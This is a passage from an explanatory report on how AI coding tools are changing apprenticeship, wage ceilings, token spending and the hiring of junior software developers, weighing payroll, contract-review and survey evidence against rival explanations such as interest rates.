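Garicano and another economist, Luis Rayo, model apprenticeship as an exchange. Apprentices cannot pay for their training in cash, so they do simple work for less than it is worth. Suppose training a junior takes $40,000 of senior time over two years. If the junior's work is worth $80,000 a year and the salary is $60,000, the firm recovers that cost in the two years. If AI cuts the value of the work to $50,000, the salary must fall to $30,000 for the firm to break even, and many graduates could not live on that.

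However, if AI makes trained experts more valuable, juniors have more to gain from training and might accept lower pay to get it. Apprenticeships survive if this effect outweighs the fall in the value of simple work. But graduates who have no savings and cannot borrow against a future salary will not be able to take the lower pay.

Another reason for the firm not to train is that a newly trained developer can leave. Firms that do not train can hire from those that do, which the programmer's blog emptysqua.re describes as free-riding. One remedy is a contract that keeps the engineer with the employer until the training has paid off. According to the blog, this would lower both profits and salaries, and Silicon Valley overtook the Boston area largely because Californian engineers could change jobs easily. Another remedy is a levy on all employers, which the government waives for those that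 train juniors. The British levy is 0.5% of payroll, which in the blog's view is too small for software firms.

Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, studied how juniors lose training in practice. In March 2026 they interviewed 14 people in South Korea for about 50 minutes each. Eight were students or recent graduates about to enter the profession, and six were engineers with at least six years of experience. Yu and Moon conclude that senior engineers now do entry-level work with AI instead of passing it to juniors.

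With AI, juniors lose what educational psychologists call productive struggle. Yu and Moon draw on research in which students who tried and failed to solve an unfamiliar problem before hearing the solution understood it better than students who got the solution first. AI removes the failed attempts, and a student cannot easily opt out when the whole class uses it. Seniors and juniors see the situation differently, so neither group corrects it.

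The interviews suggest how the training problem could arise, but fourteen people from the researchers' own networks cannot show how common it is. The juniors had not yet started work, so they described university more than employment. South Korea is also unusual because AI use at work is far higher there than in the United States, and its labour market tends to protect existing employees at the expense of new ones.

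### Faster learning, new routes and scarce seniors

Some practitioners think AI makes beginners a better investment. Kent Beck, a well-known American programmer, describes a "valley" in which a new hire costs more than they produce. He argues in *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better* that AI makes the valley shorter and shallower, so fewer juniors leave before they have earned back what they cost. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, a junior who would have spent three hours working out which programming interface to use spends twenty minutes comparing options found by AI, and uses the rest of the time to learn.

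Beck and the Korean researchers disagree about those three hours. Beck treats them as waste, but struggling through them may also teach a junior how the interfaces work. His claim applies only to firms that manage juniors for learning rather than output, which a firm under pressure to cut costs may not do. He reports what he has seen and gives no measurements. The studies of output measure how much juniors produce with AI, not what they can do after a few years of using it, so they do not settle the disagreement either.

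Other practitioners report that juniors are already worth hiring. According to a summary quoted by Willison, participants in a February 2026 retreat held by the consultancy Thoughtworks concluded that juniors are more profitable than ever and better at using AI than seniors, whose habits slow them down. The participants worried more about mid-level engineers who entered during the long hiring boom and may never have learned the fundamentals. These engineers make up most of the industry, and retraining them is hard. The software company Modular is hiring many new graduates, according to the newsletter Refactoring, because they adapt quickly to AI tools and because teams need people at different levels. Even if these firms are right about juniors, they may be too few to replace the jobs that larger employers cut.

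New routes into the profession could also open up. A beginner might start in testing, security or running systems, where code is a smaller part of the job. But Raymond and Dillon found no clear change in junior hiring for less code-heavy roles, so these have not yet made up for the lost coding jobs. Open-source projects, where many programmers used to prove themselves, are becoming less open to newcomers because they receive so many AI-written contributions. Ghostty, for example, has a rule against contributors no one has vouched for. Garicano suggests that AI could give less-trained workers an expert's knowledge while leaving the decisions to them. That could create decent jobs for people who are good with customers or equipment, though not necessarily as software developers.

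Finally, the market might correct itself. If seniors become scarce, their pay will rise, and firms that cannot afford them will start training beginners again. But this would take years. Yu and Moon counted people as senior after six years, so a firm that noticed the shortage in 2032 and responded at once would have its new seniors in 2038. In the meantime, every firm has an incentive to poach seniors instead of training its own. A firm that hires no beginners today is betting that AI will be able to do senior work by the time its own seniors leave. That bet is not absurd given the recent pace of progress, but if it succeeds, experienced developers will lose their advantage too.

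## The view that the gains go to the owners of AI

If AI learns to do senior work too, all developers will compete with agents for every task they can do, and the price of an agent's work will limit what they can charge. Economists who study automation have generalized this into an argument that most income eventually goes to the owners of the machines.

### The wage ceiling

Suppose a developer takes two hours to do a task, and an agent can do it just as well for $10 of tokens. If both versions need the same checking, no employer has a reason to pay the developer more than $10, or $5 an hour. If the token bill falls to $4, this limit on hourly pay falls to $2. The limit doesn't depend on how long the developer trained or how much the software is worth to the customer. For the gotree toolkit, it was between 40 cents and just over $3 an hour.

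If AI can do a task at a cost of *c*, people generally cannot earn much more than *c* for the same task. They may earn a little more if customers trust a person more or want someone to be responsible for failures. The cost *c* includes everything it takes to get a usable result. For example, an agent that costs $10 a run and succeeds half the time costs $20 per success, plus the cost of the time someone spends finding out which runs failed.

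Developers can escape a low wage ceiling by moving to tasks that are more expensive to do with AI. Suppose replacing an hour of a developer's work takes $1 of tokens for routine coding, $15 for debugging and $200 for system design. A developer who can do all three will design systems, and will be cheaper than AI at any wage below $200 an hour. If the price of tokens halves, that limit falls to $100.

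*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) extends this reasoning to an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough compute. In that economy, nobody's wage ends up above the cost of the compute needed to replicate the most compute-intensive task that person can do.

The labour share then falls even if wages do not. Once AI does all the work that growth depends on, output in Restrepo's model is proportional to the economy's compute plus the compute that people's work saves. For example, if people's work saves 100 units of compute and each unit produces $1, their work adds $100 to output.

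| Units of compute | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| 900 | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $10,000 | $100 | 1% |

Wages stop growing, and the owners of compute receive all the income that economic growth adds. This result depends on both AGI and compute growing without limit.

Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This covers only their total earnings, so a developer whose skill used to be scarce can still take a large pay cut. The argument can fail if the AI economy outbids everyone else for land or energy.

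### Wages can rise for a long time before they fall

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) builds on models by Acemoglu and Restrepo in which people can do every task in the economy and machines can do some of them. When machines take over another task, the people who did it compete for the remaining ones, which lowers wages. But the economy also produces more, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable and raises wages.

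The table applies their formula to one of their cases, with ten units of capital for each unit of labour and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, which is close to fixed proportions. Output and wages are shown as multiples of their levels before automation.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
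| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

For most of the table, workers get nearly all the gains, because machines are plentiful and human work is the bottleneck. Between 83% and 91%, wages fall by 85% while output keeps growing. At 91%, so few tasks still need a person that some people compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns.

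Rising pay for developers would therefore not refute the argument. This makes the argument hard to test, since nobody knows which row of the table describes software today.

In the table, the amount of capital is also fixed. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment, in which wages keep rising if investors build machines fast enough to keep labour scarce. In their simulations, wages collapse if AI learns to do every task, whether that takes five years or twenty. If AI takes over many tasks quickly but a long tail of hard ones remains, wages collapse and then recover once investment catches up. When workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars can earn more and more while most people's pay falls sharply.

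*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) challenges the prediction that the labour share will fall to zero. Seeing, moving and handling objects feel easy to people but can take machines enormous amounts of compute. If essential physical work needs more compute than the economy can spare, people will keep doing it and the labour share will stay above zero. This would protect plumbers more than programmers, who already work on computers.

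### What companies spend on tokens

The best public record of token spending comes from Ramp, which American businesses use to manage their spending. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives Ramp's figures for October, and The Next Web's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* gives those from June.

| AI spending per employee per month | June 2026 | October 2026 |
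|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of firms | $7,500 | $10,200 |
| Top 10% of firms | $611 | $801 |
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 |

At October's rate, a firm in the top 1% spends about $122,000 a year per employee on AI, while the median firm spends $196. The top 1% provide 80% of the business revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, so spending per developer is higher than these per-employee figures.

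The consultancy Gartner (2026) forecast in June that AI coding costs would pass the average developer's salary by 2028. Its press release doesn't give the salary or the current cost. Gartner expects developers to use more tokens, vendors to charge for use instead of a flat fee per user, and AI companies to raise prices because they need profits. Prices have fallen since then.

The median firm's spending is also far below Gartner's figure. Even if only one employee in fifty wrote software and used all the firm's tokens, its $16.32 per employee would come to $816 per developer a month. Heavy spenders could still raise the average above a developer's salary.

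### Tokens as part of pay

The investor Nilesh Jasani writes in an opinion piece for Asia Times that some technology companies have begun to offer token budgets as part of pay, alongside salary and shares. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, which profits when companies use more tokens, said that an engineer paid $500,000 should use $250,000 of tokens a year, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*.

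A token budget is an odd kind of pay because developers cannot spend it on rent and lose it when they leave. It benefits them if it makes them more productive and their employer later pays them for that. But if the employer holds down salaries to fund the tokens, money that would have gone to developers goes to an AI company instead.

Jasani compares AI to an automated factory for developers with unlimited budgets and to a calculator with a daily cap for the rest. He estimates that serious work with AI agents costs $4,000 per developer per month, which a large company can afford but a young startup often cannot.

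The gap in output is probably much smaller than the gap in spending, because agents that use more tokens are not reliably more accurate. Amazon and Meta dropped their token-use leaderboards in May, and Roytburg reports that companies now steer staff towards cheaper models that perform well. Budgets probably matter most for agents that work for days, and for freelancers and job seekers who pay for their own tokens.

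AI use also varies with household income. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 5,000 American adults in March and April 2026. Half of American adults live in households with incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 80% of Claude's weekly users, 60% of ChatGPT's and 37% of Meta AI's. The Claude figure is based on only 201 people and has a 90% confidence interval of 75% to 84%.

The survey counted free and paid use together, so it does not show who pays. High earners are also more likely to have jobs where AI is useful, so the pattern is not evidence that price keeps poorer Americans out. The survey does suggest that a service popular with programmers reaches mostly people who are already well off.

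### What AI companies earn and pass on

AI companies' revenue has grown very fast. Anthropic's was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Most of it came from token use and a smaller part from subscriptions (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). Anthropic went public in November at a value of about $1.5 trillion, roughly 22 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter pace. Investors who pay that much expect a large share of AI's gains to go to its owners.

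Little of the revenue is profit so far. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, although it would have made a profit without stock-based pay and charitable charges. It spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to the research firm Sacra, and has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on the same things.

OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, and its annualised revenue has been flat at about $50 billion for two months (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

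Much of the money therefore passes through the AI companies to the owners of chips and data centres. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) notes in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that the rent smaller cloud companies charge for AI chips rose 48% in a year. In Korinek and Suh's model, compute may earn very high returns while it is scarce, but it earns the same return as any other capital once investors have built enough of it, which could take a long time.

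### Token prices fall while total bills rise

Critics of the ownership view reply that competition will stop AI companies from keeping the gains. If one company charges far more than its tokens cost to produce, a rival can undercut it, and customers can switch to an open-weight model on rented machines. Prices then fall towards cost. Software makers also compete, so they pass their savings on to the people and firms that buy software.

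Prices have fallen quickly. OpenAI's *How to manage AI investments in the agentic era* (2026) reports that the price per million tokens fell 97% between GPT-4 and GPT-5.4. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, the average price American businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. It fell another 21% in the month before Kharazian's November update. Part of this fall came from customers switching to cheaper models, but AI companies also cut their prices. OpenAI, for example, reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%.

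Analysts disagree about how much open-weight models contributed to falling prices. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, lists them as a cause alongside the price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp finds that at most 3.6% of businesses use them and does not think they drive the trend. Both could be partly right, because a cheap alternative can hold prices down even when few customers switch. OpenAI's finance chief made a point of saying that Luna now costs less than some Chinese open-weight models.

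Total bills have risen because use has grown faster than prices have fallen. Tunguz reports that token use on Ramp's platform grew 85-fold between January 2025 and November 2026, while spending grew 29-fold. He estimates that a 1% price cut brings 4.3% more token use. That probably overstates the effect of price, because the models also improved greatly over that period and would have attracted customers anyway.

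More recent data suggest a weaker response. Spending rose by 1.65% in October while prices fell by about a fifth, which implies an elasticity of roughly 1.1. At an elasticity of 1, a price cut leaves the total bill unchanged and customers get all the extra tokens for free. One month of data is weak evidence, and Ramp's data miss many large contracts signed directly with AI providers. But OpenAI's flat revenue fits this pattern, as does the $600 million that Anthropic says it lost to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters.

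Competition is therefore passing part of the gain to the companies that buy tokens. Their customers benefit only if those companies cut prices too, which Ramp does not measure. Competition may also weaken. Anthropic still charged almost twice as much per token as OpenAI in September, which suggests that buyers will pay more for some models. AI companies that lose money also cannot cut prices forever.

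The reply is much less reassuring for developers. In the earlier example, AI halved the hours on a $6,000 job, and the developer lost $3,000 whether the buyer or the AI provider kept the saving. Cheaper tokens also lower the most a developer can charge. For the two-hour task, the 41% fall in token prices between March and September would cut that maximum from $5 an hour to about $3. The price fall would help freelancers who buy tokens and charge a fixed fee, and developers whose remaining work AI cannot yet do.

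## What employment, hiring and pay records show about developers

The three views lead to different predictions. If cheaper software creates more work, firms that adopt AI should employ more developers. If AI favours experience, jobs should become scarcer for young developers but not for older ones. If the gains go to the owners of AI, developers' pay should stagnate even as each developer produces more. Payroll and hiring records from 2021 to 2026 can test the predictions about jobs fairly well, but the prediction about pay only partly.

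### Young workers on American payrolls

The payroll company ADP serves firms that employ about one in six American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million of these workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They included only firms that used ADP throughout, so that firms joining or leaving ADP would not be counted as changes in employment. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure, using scores from Eloundou and colleagues, and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

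Across all ages, the study found no sign of mass displacement. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

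Software developers are in the most exposed fifth, along with accountants, receptionists and customer service staff. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, updates the figures every month. In October 2026, it reported large declines since 2022 for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups, and growth for older developers. International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026) cites Stanford research that found a fall of about 20% among the youngest developers since 2024.

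The pattern extends beyond software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a gap of 19.3 percentage points in young workers' employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. When they excluded all computer occupations, the gap was still 19.0 points. Customer service jobs show much the same split by age as software jobs. Young developers therefore seem to share a problem with other young office workers. AI could explain this, but so could any other cause that affected office work as a whole.

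Employers reduced the number of young workers by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing more. Hiring and departures have both slowed at all ages since 2022. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, but hiring in the most exposed jobs fell behind after 2022. Young people who already had developer jobs in 2022 were therefore not at unusual risk of losing them, but those still looking had a harder time getting hired.

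Base pay barely responded to AI exposure. People who stayed with the same employer got slightly smaller real pay rises in exposed jobs than in other jobs, but this was true at all ages. Starting pay for young hires had no clear link with exposure. Young developers' pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay for a while, though perhaps only because firms had cut back on hiring lower-paid young developers. Base pay leaves out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in highly paid jobs, so AI could have affected developers' total pay in ways these records don't show.

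Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on how people use its model Claude to separate automating from complementary use. Where automating use was one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average), employment grew about 10 percentage points less for workers aged 22 to 25 and about 4 points less for those aged 26 to 30. The difference was close to zero for workers over 40. Where complementary use was higher, employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew about 2 points more. The usage data cover only one AI company's customers, but the researchers consider this age pattern their most direct evidence of how AI affects jobs.

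### Young women and young men

Employment has grown more slowly for women aged 22 to 25 than for men of the same age since ChatGPT appeared, according to annual growth rates on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard.

| Occupations | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | −4.5% a year | −2.5% a year |
| Least exposed fifth | +1.3% a year | +2.7% a year |

Women did worse than men by 2.0 points a year in the jobs most exposed to AI and by 1.4 points in the least exposed. If AI were the main reason for the gap, the gap should be much wider in the most exposed jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, reports that the researchers attribute the link between gender and AI mainly to the jobs women hold. About 44% of young women work in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 32% of young men.

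Much of that exposure lies outside software, since men hold a larger share of the technical jobs in the most exposed group. The published figures do not compare young women and young men who work as developers, so it is unclear whether women developers are being hurt more than men.

### How much of the gap comes from AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as correlations, not as estimates of what AI caused. Exposed and unexposed occupations differ in many ways. One way to test whether a particular difference explains the results is to compare only occupations that are alike in that respect. The table shows how much more slowly employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. It uses a smaller sample of firms that ADP has served since 2018.

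| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in growth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Controlling for education halves the gap, and with all three controls it is no longer clearly different from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may have hurt them because a degree mostly teaches codified knowledge, which AI supplies cheaply. In that case, controlling for education hides part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the education control as a range.

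It is hard to tell whether AI or a bad market for graduates is the cause, because no occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI has more than 35% college graduates. In occupations where over 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young people fell overall, but exposure made little difference. This weakens the case that AI is the cause in software, where most people have degrees. In occupations with few graduates, exposure made a clear difference for workers up to age 30, which is harder to explain by a bad market for graduates.

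Exposed jobs did better than others in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home, and their advantage among young workers peaked in mid-2020. Their relative position has since fallen by about 30 points. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain, which had disappeared by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17 left young workers in exposed jobs in a worse relative position than in 2018 and 2019. If the end of the pandemic boom fully explained the decline, it should have stopped in late 2022.

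ADP's sample also has a larger share of large firms and exposed occupations than the American economy as a whole. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was only 2 points and could have been zero, compared with 13 points at ADP's customers. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, which include software companies, with a gap of 21 points in the survey and 23 at ADP's customers. They differ mostly in education, health care and public administration, so the payroll figures are probably a better guide to software than to the whole economy.

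Finally, the Stanford researchers think causes other than AI probably explain the early part of the decline. When they used their broadest set of controls, the falls in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024.

### Why contract dates can identify the effect of Copilot

ADP's records do not name firms, so researchers cannot tell from them which employers adopted AI. Raymond and Dillon could tell because they had GitHub's records of which customers bought Copilot. They combined these with staff histories, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, for 5,414 multinational firms from January 2021 to June 2025. The firms employ 1.6 million technical workers in the United States, or 38% of the country's programming workforce. Dillon works at Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

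A simple comparison between firms that bought Copilot and firms that did not could be used to argue either that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them. Relative to the other firms, the buyers' technical hiring fell by 10% after November 2022, but their technical workforce grew by about 7%. Both results come from the buyers' heavy hiring in 2021, which left them with more staff and a higher level of hiring to fall from.

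Raymond and Dillon therefore looked for firms that adopted Copilot at different times for reasons unrelated to hiring, and found them through GitHub's contract reviews. All the firms were already paying GitHub to store their code when the company version of Copilot went on sale in January 2023, and their contracts set regular dates for a review with GitHub's sales staff. A review is an easy time to add a product because it already brings together the lawyers, security staff and purchasing staff who must approve new software at a large company.

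Suppose two similar firms had reviews in 2023, one in February and the other in November, and neither chose its date with Copilot in mind. The firm with the February review would probably adopt Copilot earlier. If its hiring then fell behind the other firm's, Copilot would be the likely cause.

The review dates affected Copilot adoption. Before their reviews, about 4% of firms without Copilot bought it each month, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. A year after their reviews, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still awaiting review, and their technical hiring was 7.6% lower.

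Only about one reviewed firm in five adopted Copilot because of its review. If the reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, those firms account for the whole 7.6% fall, so their own hiring must have fallen by much more. Using quarterly figures, Raymond and Dillon estimate that it fell 29%, from about 55 technical hires a quarter to 39. This November 2026 estimate replaces their earlier one of 36% and is imprecise, with a range from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The 7.6% estimate for all reviewed firms is more reliable, though only just distinguishable from zero.

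Firms advertised 14% fewer technical jobs a year after the review. The adverts stayed open for as long as before, so the firms wanted fewer people rather than struggling to find them. Reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring, as they could have if the fall came from something else that happens at the same time, such as setting annual budgets. The later reviews did not reduce the hiring of accountants, whereas a general freeze on office jobs would have.

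### Which developers the firms stopped hiring

Neither total technical headcount nor departures changed detectably in the first year. The fall in hiring was small relative to the workforce. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6% fall in hiring meant 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2% of its technical workforce.

Most of the fall in hiring was among beginners. Raymond and Dillon used a language model to estimate how much of each job was coding, based on job descriptions that predate Copilot. Coding made up 47% of software engineering work, but only 19% of infrastructure engineering and 7% of systems engineering. At firms that adopted Copilot because of their review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of systems and infrastructure engineers did not fall detectably. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into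 code-heavy roles, and they estimate that adoption cut this share to 52%.

The number of experienced software engineers hired also held up, but firms became choosier. About a year after the review, new experienced hires had 1.3 more years since their first degree and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate. Firms also hired 13% fewer experienced engineers from outside, while internal appointments did not fall. Experienced developers who want to change employers therefore face a worse market, even though overall hiring was stable.

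These three figures are averages across all reviewed firms. If only the fifth of firms that adopted because of the review had raised their hiring standards, their new hires would have had over six more years of experience, when the usual average was 8.7 years. An increase that large is hard to believe, so the direction of the change is better supported than its size.

The economists Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found a similar split by seniority using résumés and job adverts. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) cites their finding that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, while senior employment hardly changed. Firms also increasingly removed tasks that AI can do from their adverts for junior jobs. Wang and colleagues find that firms changed both which junior jobs they advertised and what those jobs involved. For senior jobs, 71% of the fall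 in exposure to AI came from firms changing which jobs they advertised. A graduate who finds a junior job in 2026 may therefore do different work from a junior hired in 2021.

### How much of the hiring slump Copilot explains

Technical hiring at the firms in the Copilot study fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, from 55.3 to 39.2 hires per firm each quarter. The fall matches the estimated effect of Copilot only by coincidence. Monthly hiring at firms that never bought Copilot also fell, from 2.7% of their technical staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon calculate Copilot's share of the fall at the firms in their study under three assumptions.

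| Assumption | Hires lost per firm each quarter | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm had the average effect of reaching a review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Copilot reduced hiring only at firms that adopted because of a review | 3.0 | 19% |
| Copilot reduced hiring equally at all firms that adopted it | 8.1 | 51% |

Even if AI accounts for 51% of the slump, other causes account for about half. The 51% is not an upper limit, because firms that adopted AI without waiting for a review could have cut hiring by more. They could also have cut it by less, for example if they used AI to take on more projects.

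The loss of jobs across the economy may be smaller or larger than the fall in hiring at these firms. Graduates whom a multinational does not hire may find work at smaller companies, but firms that adopt Copilot may also win business from rivals, which then hire fewer people. The hiring cuts may also reflect what managers expect AI to do rather than what it already does. If those expectations prove too high, firms may start hiring juniors again.

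### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and remote work

The most common rival explanation is higher interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and technical hiring started to fall that month, eight months before ChatGPT was released and ten before the business version of Copilot. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, argue that interest rates and the wider economy can explain much of what others attribute to AI. Google sells AI, but the timing supports their argument for the start of the slump.

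Higher interest rates do less to explain why young people in exposed jobs fell behind their peers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*, reports Brynjolfsson's reply that construction and other jobs most sensitive to interest rates have low AI exposure, so higher rates should have hurt workers in less exposed jobs more. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly captures goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher borrowing costs affect software companies.

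The Copilot study is less vulnerable to this objection because it compares firms that face the same interest rates at the same time. A rate rise can explain why hiring fell everywhere, but not why it fell sooner at firms with an early contract review.

Companies, especially in technology, also hired too many people during the pandemic and then had to correct it. Over-hiring probably explains part of the general slump at the Copilot firms. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers fell only from 19 to 17 points, so a correction confined to the technology industry cannot explain the remaining gap.

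Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis conclude that a general decline in job openings explains most of the deterioration in young workers' prospects since 2023, and that AI plays a secondary part. When employers rarely hire or fire, people who already have jobs tend to keep them, but newcomers struggle to find work. This might hurt young people in AI-exposed jobs most, because these jobs often require a degree, so more young people in them start work after 22. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in jobs that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

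Remote work may also explain the fall in the junior share of hiring, since juniors who never meet experienced colleagues are harder to train. Lambert and Schindler find that it accounts for the fall that others link to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline. The disagreement is unresolved because the two teams used different data and defined juniors differently, one by job title and the other by age.

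### Studies that find little or no effect

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, by Humlum and Vestergaard, links Danish surveys of AI use to official records of hours and earnings. It finds no effect of AI chatbots on either, for workers or workplaces, and rules out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found the same for early-career jobs, intensive users and workplaces that had invested heavily in AI. Employers did, however, add tasks such as checking AI output.

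The Danish results are largely compatible with the American ones, though they seem to conflict. The fall in hiring that Raymond and Dillon found reduces the technical workforce by about 2% in a year, which is at the edge of what the Danish study could detect. AI can have a large effect on the few people looking for a first job while barely affecting the many who already have one. The Danish results also end two years after ChatGPT appeared, when AI tools were much weaker than they are now.

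Another Danish finding casts more doubt on the payroll evidence. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in AI-exposed jobs as in the United States, but it was no greater at firms that encouraged staff to use AI. If AI caused the decline, it should have been greater at those firms. The test is imperfect because employees can use chatbots without encouragement, and managers may stop hiring juniors after reading about AI, even if they haven't given staff AI tools.

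In a study for the US Census Bureau, the economist Tucker used official data on hiring by age, industry and state. Early-career hiring fell in the industries more exposed to AI immediately after ChatGPT's release, which broadly agrees with the payroll figures. Tucker also found that interest rates explain little of the difference between industries. But some of the decline may have started earlier, and few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks, so the immediate fall may have had other causes.

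Studies of total employment mostly find no job losses from AI. Yale's Budget Lab, using the monthly government survey of households, finds no relationship between AI exposure and employment. Johnston and Makridis found that employment grew in more exposed sectors up to 2024. These findings don't rule out job losses among beginners, who are too small a group to noticeably change the totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the ADP sample in November 2022.

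Bharat Chandar, one of the Stanford researchers, and Bouke Klein Teeselink warn in their 2026 paper *AI and Labor Around the World* that comparisons between firms with and without AI have their own weaknesses. Firms choose when to adopt AI, researchers often measure adoption badly, employers may act in anticipation, and workers turned away by one firm may go to another. Raymond and Dillon use contract reviews to address the choice of timing and GitHub's sales records to address the measurement problem. They also found no rush to buy Copilot just before a review, but they cannot track the people these firms did not hire.

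### Job adverts, official forecasts and layoffs

More recent figures suggest that demand for developers is recovering. The job site Indeed's index of American software job adverts fell from 233.8 at its 2022 peak to 61.1 in May 2025 and had risen to 78.1 by October 2026, according to International Business Times. That is 28% above the low point but only a third of the peak. Extern, another firm that tracks adverts, counted about 174,000 for software engineers in October, up from 139,000 in July. These figures are not broken down by experience, so the recovery could be mainly in senior jobs.

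The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of programmers to continue its long decline, falling by 7% between 2025 and 2035, partly because of AI. It expects the larger group of software developers to keep growing. Anthropic's research found that people already use AI for about 75% of programmers' tasks, the highest share of any occupation. The two forecasts fit the argument that people who mainly write code, as programmers do, are most at risk.

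News reports more often cite layoffs that employers attribute to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the reasons American employers give when they announce cuts. From January to October 2026, employers blamed AI for 121,401 cuts, about 20% of the total and more than double the 54,836 for all of 2025. Technology companies announced 171,501 cuts for all reasons, more than any other industry.

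The AI figure is weak evidence about developers because it covers every industry and counts planned job cuts, not completed ones. It also depends on the reasons employers choose to give. A company that over-hired or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient, while another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. An employer may also cut staff to pay for AI that does none of the work those staff did. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says the money for these roles is going to AI, whether or not AI is replacing the roles themselves.

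The monthly counts of job cuts that employers attribute to AI vary far more than the use of AI at work could. Employers announced 38,579 such cuts in May, a record, and 1,265 in October, the lowest figure of the year. A few large announcements, or a change in the reasons companies find convenient to give, can explain such a swing.

Layoff counts miss the main way employers appear to be adjusting, which is by hiring fewer people. A firm that hires six graduates instead of ten has no layoffs to report. Layoffs may still matter more in some places than in the ADP sample as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Californian study that found tentative signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

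### What the records mean for the three views

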